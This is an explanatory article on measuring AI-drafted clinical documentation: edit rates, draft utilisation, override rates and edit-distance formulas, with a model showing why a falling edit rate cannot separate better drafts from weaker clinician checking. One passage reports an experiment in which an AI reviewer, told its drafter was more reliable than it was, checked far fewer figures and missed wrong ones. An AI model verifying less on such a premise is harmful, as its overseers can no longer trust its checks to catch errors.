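# Edit Rates and Acceptance of AI Drafts as Signals of Output Quality

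## AI drafts in clinics and why their edits are counted

Generative AI systems, which write new text in response to an input, now produce first versions of many clinical documents. They turn a recorded consultation into a visit note, summarize a hospital stay, or propose a reply to a patient's message in an online portal. A clinician reads the proposed text and then edits it, accepts it unchanged, or discards it. In this setting, a *draft* is the text the AI system produces for review, and the *final text* is the version the clinician signs into the medical record or sends to the patient. Software that records a consultation and drafts the note is called an *ambient scribe*.

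Electronic record systems log what clinicians do with each draft, so a hospital can measure how often they change the text and by how much. *Edit rate* covers both measures. A low edit rate can result from good drafts, but also from clinicians who have stopped reading them closely.

Drafts of this kind are now routine in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimate in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 42% generated portal messages with AI and 34% generated discharge summaries for patients. Their estimates are based on answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. A hospital that has given a scribe to twenty volunteers counts the same as one that has given it to everybody, so these figures don't measure how often clinicians use the tools. In Stanford's emergency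 department, for example, physicians used the available scribe in only 18.2% of the 10,344 visits examined in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026).

Figures for Britain vary more. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 general practitioners (GPs) and found that 40% used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. Another survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, found that 14% of 1,003 GPs used one in August 2025. Use may have grown between the two surveys, or they may have reached different kinds of doctors. Men made up 58% of Derksen's respondents, compared with 41% of GPs in England.

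### One note and one reply

When a patient comes to Stanford's emergency department with a painful ankle, for example, the physician can record the conversation in a phone app that is part of the hospital's record system, made by Epic, the market-leading American vendor. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then writes a note from the transcript. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for ambient scribes in general. At Stanford, the draft arrives within minutes of the end of the recording and fills four sections of the note: the history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section attests that the patient knew of the recording and that the clinician reviewed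 the text. The physician corrects the draft where needed and signs it.

Nearly all electronic record systems keep an audit log, a chronological list of who opened or changed what, and when. Preiksaitis and colleagues used two Epic datasets. The first, a user action log, totals the time each physician spends on activities such as writing notes. It stops counting after five seconds of inactivity, so it may miss some of the time a physician spends reading a draft without typing or scrolling. The second, an attribution table, counts the characters in a note by how they were entered. An edit can therefore show up as typed characters alongside the AI scribe's, and a section with no typed characters looks as if the physician accepted it unchanged. Deletions are harder to see because deleted text may leave nothing to count. A physician who deletes the whole draft may appear never to have used the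 scribe, since the researchers identified scribe visits by the presence of AI-generated characters. A hospital that wants to see deletions has to keep the draft and compare it with the final text.

Other scribes run in their own application, so the edits that get logged depend on where the clinician makes them. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) studied a Swedish health provider whose clinicians can edit a draft in the scribe's application before transferring it to the record. Some of the researchers work for the vendor. The application timed editing from the first change to the last, including pauses. Of 376,596 notes, 138,196 (37%) had no logged edit, although the researchers report about 42%.

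Conversations with users suggested that clinicians had transferred some of these notes unchanged, corrected others in the medical record after transfer, and abandoned the rest and written their own. All three left a zero in the scribe's log. The system tracks transfers, but the researchers did not have those data and could not tell how many notes fell into each group. Editing time is just as hard to interpret, because it is zero both for a clinician who reads a draft for two minutes and finds nothing to correct and for one who never reads it. The application requires a review period before any transfer, but that does not guarantee that anyone reads the draft.

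*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at UC San Diego in which a language model drafted answers to patient messages about refills, results, paperwork and general questions. The draft usually reached the physician's inbox within a minute. The physician then pressed either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The access log recorded when the physician selected the message, pressed the button and sent the reply. The researchers called the time from selecting the message to pressing the button "read time", and the time from pressing the button to sending the reply "reply time". Read time covers the patient's message as well as the draft, so it does not show how long the physician spent checking the draft.

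Tai-Seale and colleagues include a reply to a patient whose knee had improved but whose elbow hurt. The AI draft suggested that the elbow might need an X-ray or a referral for physical therapy. The physician kept the friendly opening sentence and replaced most of the rest, explaining that X-rays would probably show little without an acute injury and asking the patient to come in for an examination first. The draft had 103 words and the sent reply had 59. The system added a line below the reply saying that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. It adds this line by default, even when nobody has changed the draft.

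The usual acceptance rate for message drafts is *draft utilisation*, the share of replies that clinicians start from the draft. It counts button presses, which can be misleading. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital, where the software does not let anyone send a draft directly. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58%. On one measure of shared words, only 227 of those 529 replies matched the draft by 10% or more. The researchers suspect that some clinicians pressed the button by mistake and then cleared the text. Comparing the draft with the sent message identifies such cases, as well as drafts sent unchanged.

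### Why quality is hard to check directly

A hospital would rather know how good the drafts are than how much its staff edit them, but quality is hard to measure, partly because no single correct note exists. Someone has to decide what matters in a conversation and what the note can safely leave out, and competent physicians decide differently. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different scribes processed the same encounter, only 35.8% of their statements agreed. Some of that disagreement comes from errors and some from different choices about what to include. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at UC Davis Health to look for omissions, defined as information the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. Under that definition, physicians with different habits would find different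 omissions in the same note.

Very small errors can also matter. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike. She also describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, but the draft recorded her as a vegetarian. A reader who was not in the room is unlikely to spot such a mistake because the note is fluent and plausible. The recording would show what was said, but many sites do not keep it. The Swedish system stores no audio, and O´Kane and colleagues favour automatic deletion of recordings and transcripts where appropriate.

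Expert review takes time even when the form is short. Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 to rate ten drafts on each of two days. The form covered wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. Despite regular reminders, most physicians rated fewer drafts than asked, and together they rated only 356 of 7,545, or 4.7%. Nineteen of the 356 (5.3%) contained an error that the physician rated as a serious risk to the patient if left in. With so few ratings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3% to 8%, so a health system would need far more to detect improvement from one quarter to the next. Taylor and colleagues doubt whether this kind of human review is practical for long-term monitoring.

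More rigorous designs exist, but they cost more. TechTarget describes a study in which clinicians and 11 scribes wrote notes from the same recordings of standardised primary care visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. This allows a fair comparison, but only for one set of staged visits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* observes that expert ratings often rely on simulated or curated notes, which may differ from those written in routine practice. O'Kane and colleagues also found that notes tend to score higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that quality scores do not consistently track clinical safety.

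The product also changes. Before the Dutch hospital switched on its message drafts, a team tested each version of the instructions to the model on at least 20 past messages per category, and six physicians tried the result for three months. Such tests describe the system only as it was at launch. In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) stress that the vendor may update or retrain a scribe's language model at any time. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians reported that after an upgrade the drafts used more formal language and repeated diagnoses less often. These changes were welcome, but a careful rating from before the upgrade no longer described the tool they were using.

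### Why edits and acceptances attract monitors

Counting edits avoids most of this trouble. Clinicians have to correct drafts anyway, so nobody needs to recruit raters or send reminders. The person correcting a draft usually held the conversation, and so knows things that an outside expert would have to reconstruct. The count can cover every draft, while a review covers only a sample, and it continues after each software update. Once the record system or the vendor has set up the calculation, measuring another thousand notes costs almost nothing. The Swedish study had logs for hundreds of thousands of notes, a thousand times as many as the UC Davis physicians rated.

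Hospitals and researchers already use edit counts. Managers at the Swedish sites can monitor edit and transfer rates to check that staff use the scribe properly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages and lists message length and *edit distance* as common measures. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text.

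Data on edits can be incomplete, and a hospital that uses a vendor's figures depends on the vendor to supply them. Taylor and colleagues wanted the vendor's figure for the percentage of words changed in each note, but because of technical problems they got it for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

An edit rate is a *proxy signal*, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one, here the quality of the draft. Hospitals most need to know whether drafts contain *consequential errors*, meaning errors or omissions that could affect care if they stay in the final text. A count of changed words gives a wrong dose about the same weight as a clumsy phrase. Sanmark and colleagues could not determine which edits in their data were made for patient safety and which were made to suit the clinician's taste in wording. The edit rate also depends on the clinician reading the draft, so it can change even when the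 quality of the drafts does not.

### How the checking can weaken

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence. One draft at UC Davis wrongly included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician noticed. A physician who remembered giving different advice but kept the instruction because it was in the draft would be showing automation bias.

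*Complacency* is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. A GP whose last two hundred drafts were fine may sign the next one after a glance and miss that it lists the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own (another error from the UC Davis list). Jacob Childers, a physician at a Texas clinic, said in TechTarget's *Why one clinic lets physicians choose when & how* that clinicians come to trust the scribe to capture what they need and "you don't have to worry about it". He meant this as praise, and a scribe that needed constant checking would be of little use, but complacency comes from the same trust.

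*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability through reliance on a system. A trainee who has always started from a drafted assessment may find it hard to write one alone, and may not notice what a draft lacks. This risk deserves attention because, as Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out, clinicians sort information and test hypotheses while they write, so writing the note is part of the thinking. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of respondents were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, though this figure measures concern rather than actual loss.

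Each of these can lower the edit rate while the drafts stay the same. Taylor and colleagues treat the percentage of words changed as a secondary indicator of note quality. They also propose watching the numbers of heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians have become less vigilant, so the same data have to serve both purposes. If a clinic's physicians change three in five drafts in January and two in five in June, and the vendor has upgraded the scribe in between, the upgrade may have removed errors that the physicians used to correct. Or the physicians may have got used to the tool and now sign errors they would have caught in January. The clinic needs to know which happened, but the log would have the same entries either way.

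## How edit, acceptance and override rates are calculated

A clinic whose physicians change three in five drafts has measured its *share edited*, the fraction of drafts that clinicians change at all before signing or sending them:

share edited = drafts changed ÷ drafts counted

The unedited share is 100% minus the edited share, so if users change 300 of 500 drafts, 60% are edited and 40% are unedited. Neither figure depends on the size of the changes, so a draft with one deleted comma and a draft with a rewritten treatment plan each count as one edited draft.

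Deciding which drafts to count is harder. Suppose an AI scribe produces 1,000 drafts. Clinicians edit and sign 450, sign 150 unchanged and never use the other 400. The edit rate is 75% of the drafts they used but 45% of all the drafts produced. If the software counts every unedited draft as accepted, it will report an acceptance rate of 55%, although clinicians signed only 15% of the drafts unchanged.

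Sanmark and colleagues excluded the Swedish notes with no recorded edits from their analysis of editing time, because including them could have made the scribe look more efficient than it was. This is a cautious choice for measuring time, but the remaining notes were all edited, so they can't be used to calculate the share of notes that were edited. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* has the same limitation because it sampled only notes that clinicians had changed.

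### Counting the changes

Software measures how much of a draft changed by comparing it with the final text and counting the edits. This count, called edit distance, can be in characters or words. *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching* gives an example in which turning "glycemic" into "glycemias" takes two character edits, inserting an "a" and substituting "s" for "c". Counted in words, the same change is one substitution.

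Edit distance has no operation for moving text. If a physician moves a 20-word sentence from the end of a note to the beginning, the move can count as 20 word deletions and 20 word insertions, even though the information stays the same. Clinicians at UC Irvine often moved text, for instance from the narrative into a labelled section for past history.

Some researchers count larger units. In the UC Irvine sample, the researchers grouped 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements by sentence, which gave 713 "edit units". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared whole sentences and scored how similar each draft sentence was to its counterpart in the final note. A score of 97 or more counted as no change, and a score from 75 up to 97 counted as a replacement. Below 75, the software recorded one dropped sentence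 and one new one, so a heavily rewritten sentence counts as two edits and a lightly rewritten one as one.

The upper threshold matters more for safety. If the similarity score compares characters, as common ones do, removing one zero from a dose in a 60-character sentence leaves a score of about 99, and the software would class the sentence as unchanged. This did little harm to Zhou's study, which looked for words such as "likely" and "possibly", but a hospital using the same method to find dose corrections could miss them.

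Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, propose the "atomic edit", the smallest change that serves a single intention of the clinician. A physician who corrects a drug's name in three places for one reason has made one atomic edit. This unit is probably the closest to what a physician would call a correction, but the intention has to be inferred from the text. The researchers, several of whom work for the scribe vendor Abridge, used a language model to infer it, so the count depends on the model's judgement as well as the clinician's.

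### Dividing by the length of the text

Long notes offer more to change, so most studies divide the number of edits by a length to get the *percentage changed*. One version uses whichever text is longer:

percentage changed = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, used this version, counted in characters, for hospital summaries at NYU. The vendor in the UC Davis pilot reported how much of the note survived, and Taylor and colleagues converted the result into a percentage of words changed:

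percentage retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final note)

Word edits here are additions, substitutions and deletions. Another option is to measure how much the draft and the edited text overlap. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with edited notes using ROUGE scores, which come from research on automatic summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is twice the number of words the two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both, so identical texts score 1.

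For example, a 100-word draft might tell a patient to take 500 micrograms of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, when the physician prescribed 50. The physician deletes a zero, which changes 1% of the words and less than 0.2% of the characters. A colleague receives another 100-word draft, which has no errors, and replaces 40 of its words with abbreviations and phrases she prefers, for a word edit rate of 40%. The harmless edit therefore has a rate 40 times as high as the one that prevented a tenfold overdose.

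Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of a one-word error in slides on the National Academies website. A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and her physician decided to stop it. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting that takes one substitution. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of how people write with language models, criticises edit distance for this reason and proposes weighting edits by the content they affect, which requires someone to first decide how much weight each kind of content gets.

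The choice of denominator matters when an edit changes the length of the text. If a physician deletes 120 words from a 200-word draft, 80 remain. Dividing by the longer text gives 120 ÷ 200, or 60% changed. The vendor formula gives 1 − (120 ÷ 80), or minus 50% retained, although all 80 remaining words came from the draft. The result is negative whenever the edits outnumber the words in the final note, which happens when a physician deletes more than half of a draft and adds nothing. The highest value among the UC Davis notes was exactly 100% changed, so the vendor may cap the figure.

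The formula works better when an edit lengthens the draft. If a physician expands an 80-word draft to 200 words, the formula gives 40% retained, which is the draft's true share of the final note. The table compares the measures on all four edits, assuming that replaced and added words appear nowhere else in the text.

| | Correct one dose (100 words) | Restyle 40 words (100 words) | Cut 200 words to 80 | Expand 80 words to 200 |
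|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Edits ÷ words in draft | 1% | 40% | 60% | 150% |
| Edits ÷ words in longer text | 1% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Vendor formula, retained | 99% | 60% | −50% | 40% |
| ROUGE-1 similarity | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The same problem occurs with real texts. In Tai-Seale and colleagues, the physician who answered the patient with the sore elbow turned a 103-word draft into a 59-word reply. That takes at least 44 deletions, which is 43% of the longer text and 75% of the final one. The physician also reworded most of what was left, so the true count is higher, and at 60 or more edits the vendor formula would give a negative share retained.

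*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that, over 248 visits, the scribe drafted 44,589 words, and the doctors deleted 2,274 of them and added 18,140. A vendor could truthfully advertise that doctors kept 95% of the drafted words. Deletions and additions together equal 46% of the drafts' length, or 38% of the length of the notes the doctors submitted.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a lot of editing. DiMaio and colleagues describe a mean ROUGE-1 score of 0.71 as light editing, while Small and colleagues describe a mean of 31.5% of characters changed in the AI drafts as substantial. The two scales can't be converted into each other, but the difference between the two sets of notes is probably much smaller than the words "light" and "substantial" imply.

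### Change in meaning

Small and colleagues also tried to measure how much the editing altered the meaning of a summary. They used a language model trained on clinical notes to turn each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The usual comparison between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. Then:

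change in meaning = 1 − cosine similarity

For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5. The similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, so the change in meaning is 4%.

On this measure, residents changed 2.4% of the meaning of the AI summaries and nearly a third of the characters. Much of what they changed was probably wording, which embeddings are useful for discounting, but they are less useful for the dose error. Small and colleagues explain that notes about pneumonia and influenza score as more similar than notes about pneumonia and a knee replacement, which suggests that the score mostly follows the subject of a text. A note that continues tacrolimus and one that stops it have the same subject, so a single embedding for the whole note would probably barely change. A tiny change in meaning on this measure therefore doesn't show that the edit was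 unimportant.

### Acceptance and override rates

For message drafts, the basic calculation is:

draft utilisation = replies started from the draft ÷ replies counted

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a pilot in primary care and gastroenterology in which the usage rate could be 11%, 14% or 20%, depending on the calculation. The average clinician sent 79.3 replies, had a draft available for 59.4 of them and used 8.6 drafts. That is 11% of all replies, or 14% of the replies for which a draft existed. The published rate is 20%, because the researchers calculated a rate for each clinician and then averaged them. This method gives a clinician who answered ten messages the same weight as one who answered three hundred, and the clinicians with few messages seem to have used drafts more often.

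The numerator varies too. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found 58% utilisation at the Dutch hospital, but this falls to 25% if only replies that matched the draft by at least 10% count as used.

The *override rate* comes from older software that warns prescribers about doses, allergies and drug interactions. It is the share of alerts or suggestions that the user dismisses:

override rate = alerts dismissed ÷ alerts shown

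If a system shows 500 alerts and prescribers dismiss 400, accept 60 and leave 40 unanswered, the override rate is 80%. Leaving out the unanswered alerts raises it to 87%. An alert that appears five times while a prescriber completes one order can add five dismissals for one decision. A prescriber who closes a dose warning and then lowers the dose is recorded as overriding the alert, despite having followed it.

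Clinicians usually accept or dismiss an alert, but they can also keep part of a draft. The nearest equivalent to an override is a discarded draft, so a hospital comparing its alerts with its message drafts should compare dismissed alerts with discarded drafts and leave out edited drafts.

### Time from draft to signature

Record systems also store when a draft became available and when the clinician signed the final text. The difference is the time from draft to signature. If a draft arrives at 10:05 and the clinician signs at 17:35, that time is seven and a half hours, though the clinician may have spent only two minutes reading the draft.

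*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* shows that elapsed time can fall by hours without a drop in editing time. In a network of emergency departments, clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier with AI drafts for patients they admitted or kept for observation, and 6.0 hours earlier for patients they sent home. They finished earlier because they started earlier. The 164 clinicians who wrote notes both ways spent about as long actively editing with AI (a median of 19.2 minutes) as without it (18.4 minutes).

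Time stamps can mislead even within a single session. DiMaio and colleagues did not rely on them because therapists often paused or switched to other tasks halfway through a note. Instead, an observer timed the therapists in video meetings, which gave cleaner figures but covered only 18 notes. In the Dutch data, median read time was 53 seconds when clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft and 54 seconds when they discarded nearly all of it, so read time did not distinguish used drafts from rejected ones.

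### Gaps in the logs

Some drafts are never read, for example when a message system drafts an answer while the physician is already phoning the patient. Counting these drafts as unedited makes the system's drafts look better, and counting them as rejected makes them look worse. Excluding drafts can also skew the results. Zhou and colleagues began with 98,311 pairs of draft and final note sections and kept 62,811 after removing those in which the clinician's text was empty or the specialty was missing. Some of the empty sections may be ones where the clinician rejected the whole draft. If so, the results leave out the drafts that clinicians judged most harshly.

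When a physician pastes a laboratory result or last month's medication list into a note, a count of insertions also treats those words as corrections, even though the AI scribe had only the conversation to work from. This is one form of *ungrounded edit*, a change based on information or judgement that the AI system's inputs did not contain. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in a set of 30,000 encounters contained at least one ungrounded edit. Such edits can be correct and important for the patient, but they don't show that the system used its inputs poorly.

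When users copy a draft and paste it into the record, the record system may hold only the pasted text, with no draft to compare it with. O'Kane and colleagues describe a comparison of scribes in which most required users to do this. Something similar may have happened to the 248 emergency notes. The drafted words plus the added words minus the deleted words come to 60,455, but the submitted notes contain 54,140. The missing words, about 6,300, may have been lost on the way into the record without being logged as deletions.

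At UC Irvine, clinicians could insert the history, examination, results and assessment sections separately. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians used the scribe only for the sections they considered more reliable. For example, if each of the four sections is 100 words long, a physician might insert the history and results unchanged and write the other two by hand. Software that compares only the inserted sections would find no edits. The edit rate could reach 50% if the software compares the whole draft with the whole note, because at least part of the handwritten half would count as changed. As clinicians learn which sections to avoid, the edit rate for inserted sections would fall even if the scribe never improved.

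Comparing the draft only with the signed note also misses corrections made after signing. If a physician signs a draft without editing it, then notices a wrong dose and files an addendum, the log still lists the draft as accepted unchanged.

### What a published rate must state

Two rates are comparable only if their publishers state how they made the following choices:

- Which drafts they counted: all that the system produced, those that clinicians opened, or those that reached the record. This includes what they did with discarded and untouched drafts.
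- Which two texts they compared, and when the software saved each one. A comparison of whole notes differs from a comparison of inserted sections, and either may ignore addenda.
- What counts as one edit: a character, a word, a sentence or something larger. Readers also need to know how the method treats moved text and whether small differences count as no change.
- The denominator, written out as a formula.
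- How they averaged. If 40 of 100 notes have no edits and the other 60 average 20% changed, the mean is 12% with the unedited notes and 20% without them. Pooling all the words gives a third figure, and averaging by clinician can give a fourth.
- The dates, the specialties, the type of text and the version of the software. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, advises organisations to calibrate thresholds to a local baseline and to revisit them as the intensity of use and the mix of patients change.

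## Why a falling edit rate has more than one possible cause

Suppose a clinic settles all of these choices, counts the same way every quarter, and sees its share edited fall from 57% to 53.5%. A small model with three quantities shows what its managers can conclude from the fall:

- *p* is the share of drafts that contain a consequential error.
- *d* is the catch rate, the probability that the reviewer notices such an error and corrects it.
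- *s* is the share of drafts that clinicians edit for other reasons, whether or not the draft contains an error.

Even perfect drafts would not bring *s* to zero, because clinicians can write different but equally acceptable notes of the same visit (*Objectify, Don't Delete*, 2026). In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who face more scrutiny over billing and legal risk reported rewriting more, partly to fit the norms of their specialty.

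Reviewers catch and correct an error in a share *pd* of all drafts. Of the remaining drafts, they change a share *s* anyway. So:

share edited = pd + s(1 − pd)

An error reaches the final text when the draft contains one and the reviewer misses it:

share signed with an error = p(1 − d)

The second formula doesn't contain *s* because a physician can edit a draft, for example by reordering its paragraphs, and still sign it without noticing a wrong dose.

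Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 0.20, *d* is 0.70 and *s* is 0.50. Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 contain a consequential error, and reviewers correct 140 of them. They also change half of the other 860, or 430. In total they edit 570 drafts, or 57%, and sign 60 that still contain a consequential error. The table adds three states the clinic could be in a few months later.

| | p | d | s | Drafts corrected per 1,000 | Share edited | Signed with an error per 1,000 |
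|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 140 | 57% | 60 |
| Better drafts | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 70 | 53.5% | 30 |
| Weaker checking | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 70 | 53.5% | 130 |
| Less restyling | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.459 | 140 | 53.5% | 60 |

The managers would see 53.5% whether the number of signed errors had halved, more than doubled or stayed the same.

### Why more of the same data does not help

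With 1,000 drafts a quarter, a fall of 3.5 points could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. With 10,000 drafts a quarter, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points, and the clinic can be confident that the rate fell. It still can't tell why, because it has one measured number and three unknowns. All three states would produce the same share of edited drafts, so logging more drafts can't distinguish between them.

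We can't put an upper limit on the number of signed errors from the share of drafts edited. A rate of 53.5% is compatible both with flawless drafts that clinicians like to restyle (*p* = 0, *s* = 0.535) and with an error in every draft that reviewers never notice (*p* = 1, *d* = 0, *s* = 0.535).

Reading the edits helps a little. Jeong and colleagues separate edits to clinical content, such as correcting a fact or restoring an omission, from edits to format and style. They also separate changes that most clinicians would want from personal ones, such as preferring bullet points to prose. A clinic that sorted its edits this way could count corrections, and if the count stayed at 140 per 1,000 drafts while the edit rate fell, that would point to less restyling. But the count would fall to 70 if drafts had half as many errors and clinicians caught the same share, or if drafts had the same number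 of errors and clinicians caught half the share, because the log of corrections contains only the product *pd*.

Better drafts and weaker checking leave different numbers of errors in the drafts that clinicians sign unedited. In both cases clinicians sign 465 of 1,000 drafts unedited, but 15 of those 465 contain an error if the drafts improved, compared with 65 if checking weakened. To tell which happened, someone other than the original reviewer can check the unedited drafts, or researchers can place known errors in drafts and count how many of them reviewers catch.

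Asking the same physicians to rate the drafts doesn't fully solve this. The UC Davis physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so their 5.3% is closer to *pd* than to *p*, although people filling in a rating form probably look harder than usual.

### Better drafts may get less checking

The table changes one quantity at a time, but an upgrade could change two. Suppose it halves *p* to 0.10, and clinicians notice the improvement and check drafts less, so *d* falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The share edited drops to 52%, a bigger fall than better drafts alone would cause, and clinicians still sign 60 errors per 1,000 drafts. The vendor could rightly claim to have halved the errors in its drafts, but patients would be no safer. If *d* fell to 0.20 instead, the share edited would be 51% and clinicians would sign 80 errors per 1,000 drafts.

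Nobody has to be careless for this to happen. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs minutes of checking against the cost of missing an error. The chance of finding an error that is there rises with checking time *t*, but each minute adds less than the one before:

d = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of review is expected to save less than a minute. This happens when the share of drafts with an undetected error, *p*(1 − *d*), has fallen to κ ÷ (*c* − *R*), where *c* is the loss from a missed error and *R* is the time it takes to repair one, both in minutes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and the loss from missing it is 600. The reviewer stops when about 0.85% of drafts (5 ÷ 590) still have an undetected error.

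That threshold doesn't depend on *p*. The reviewer checks for about 16 minutes when 20% of drafts contain errors and about 12 minutes when 10% do, and in both cases 8.5 errors per 1,000 drafts get through. A better system saves time but leaves the final text as faulty as before, until the drafts are so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The share edited would fall as *p* falls, so it would be a good proxy for the quality of the drafts but useless as one for the quality of what clinicians sign.

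The result depends on the reviewer knowing the true error rate. A reviewer who believes the drafts are ten times as reliable as they are lets through ten times as many errors, provided the drafts are bad enough that the reviewer still checks them. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. An AI reviewer following a prompt is weak evidence about physicians, and 16 minutes is far longer than most of them could spend on a note. The useful part is the reasoning about how reviewers weigh checking time against missed errors, which doesn't depend on those numbers.

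*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which workers can do a task themselves, let an AI do it and check the result, or let an AI do it unchecked. The benefit of checking is proportional to the share of outputs that are wrong, so halving the errors halves the benefit of the same effort. Workers also consider their own time, while much of the harm from failures falls on the institution, so they may check less than their employer would want. Small differences in a worker's ability to spot errors can produce abrupt switches between checking and not checking. If clinicians behave like this, the average catch rate in a clinic could fall because a few people stop checking while the rest check as much as before.

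Reviewers may also edit less out of complacency, without weighing whether a correction is worth the effort. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted in Medical Economics (2026) that after 49 perfect notes he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth. His hospital has no technical check that a physician has read a note before signing it.

Reviewers can also make few edits while checking thoroughly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed only about 8.3% of the content. Their review time did not fall, because they were responsible for the reports and still verified everything. A test with 24 cases is too short for habits to form, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would stay careful over time.

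### Message drafts that clinicians discard

Replies to patients need another quantity, since a clinician can ignore the draft and write the answer herself. Let *w* be the share of drafts that clinicians discard because writing is quicker, regardless of errors. To keep things simple, assume that they also discard every draft in which they catch a consequential error. Then:

draft utilisation = (1 − w)(1 − pd)

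share of drafts sent with an error = (1 − w) × p(1 − d)

With *w* at 0.60 and the same starting values for *p* and *d*, utilisation is 34.4%, and clinicians send 24 messages with an error per 1,000 drafts. Halving the error rate *p* raises utilisation to 37.2% and lowers faulty messages to 12. Halving the catch rate *d* instead also raises utilisation to 37.2%, but faulty messages rise to 52. If *w* falls to 0.50 while *p* and *d* keep their starting values, perhaps because the drafts got shorter, utilisation rises to 43%. The drafts are as error-prone as before, but clinicians send 30 faulty messages because they use more drafts.

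In this example, a modest change in convenience affects utilisation about three times as much as halving the errors does. If clinicians corrected the errors they caught instead of discarding the draft, utilisation would be 1 − *w*, and errors would not affect it.

Writing a reply from scratch is often quicker than editing a draft. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who answered patients' questions on their own wrote about 90 characters on average, roughly one sentence. When they edited an AI draft, the answers averaged 335 characters, even though the doctors often worked to shorten them. Someone who would have replied in one sentence gains little from a paragraph that she has to read, verify and trim. In the model by Huang and colleagues, too, a worker who is fast enough without help does better not to delegate. Two physicians who receive equally good drafts can therefore have very different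 utilisation. A hospital can't learn from utilisation whether its drafts are accurate, although a draft that saves no time is arguably a poor one.

### Where the model is too simple

A draft can contain several errors, but the model treats each draft as either faulty or sound, and each faulty draft as either corrected or not. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents and researchers read 11 scripted visits aloud to two commercial scribes. The 44 resulting drafts contained 127 errors, consequential or not. Thirteen drafts had none, so the other 31 averaged about four each.

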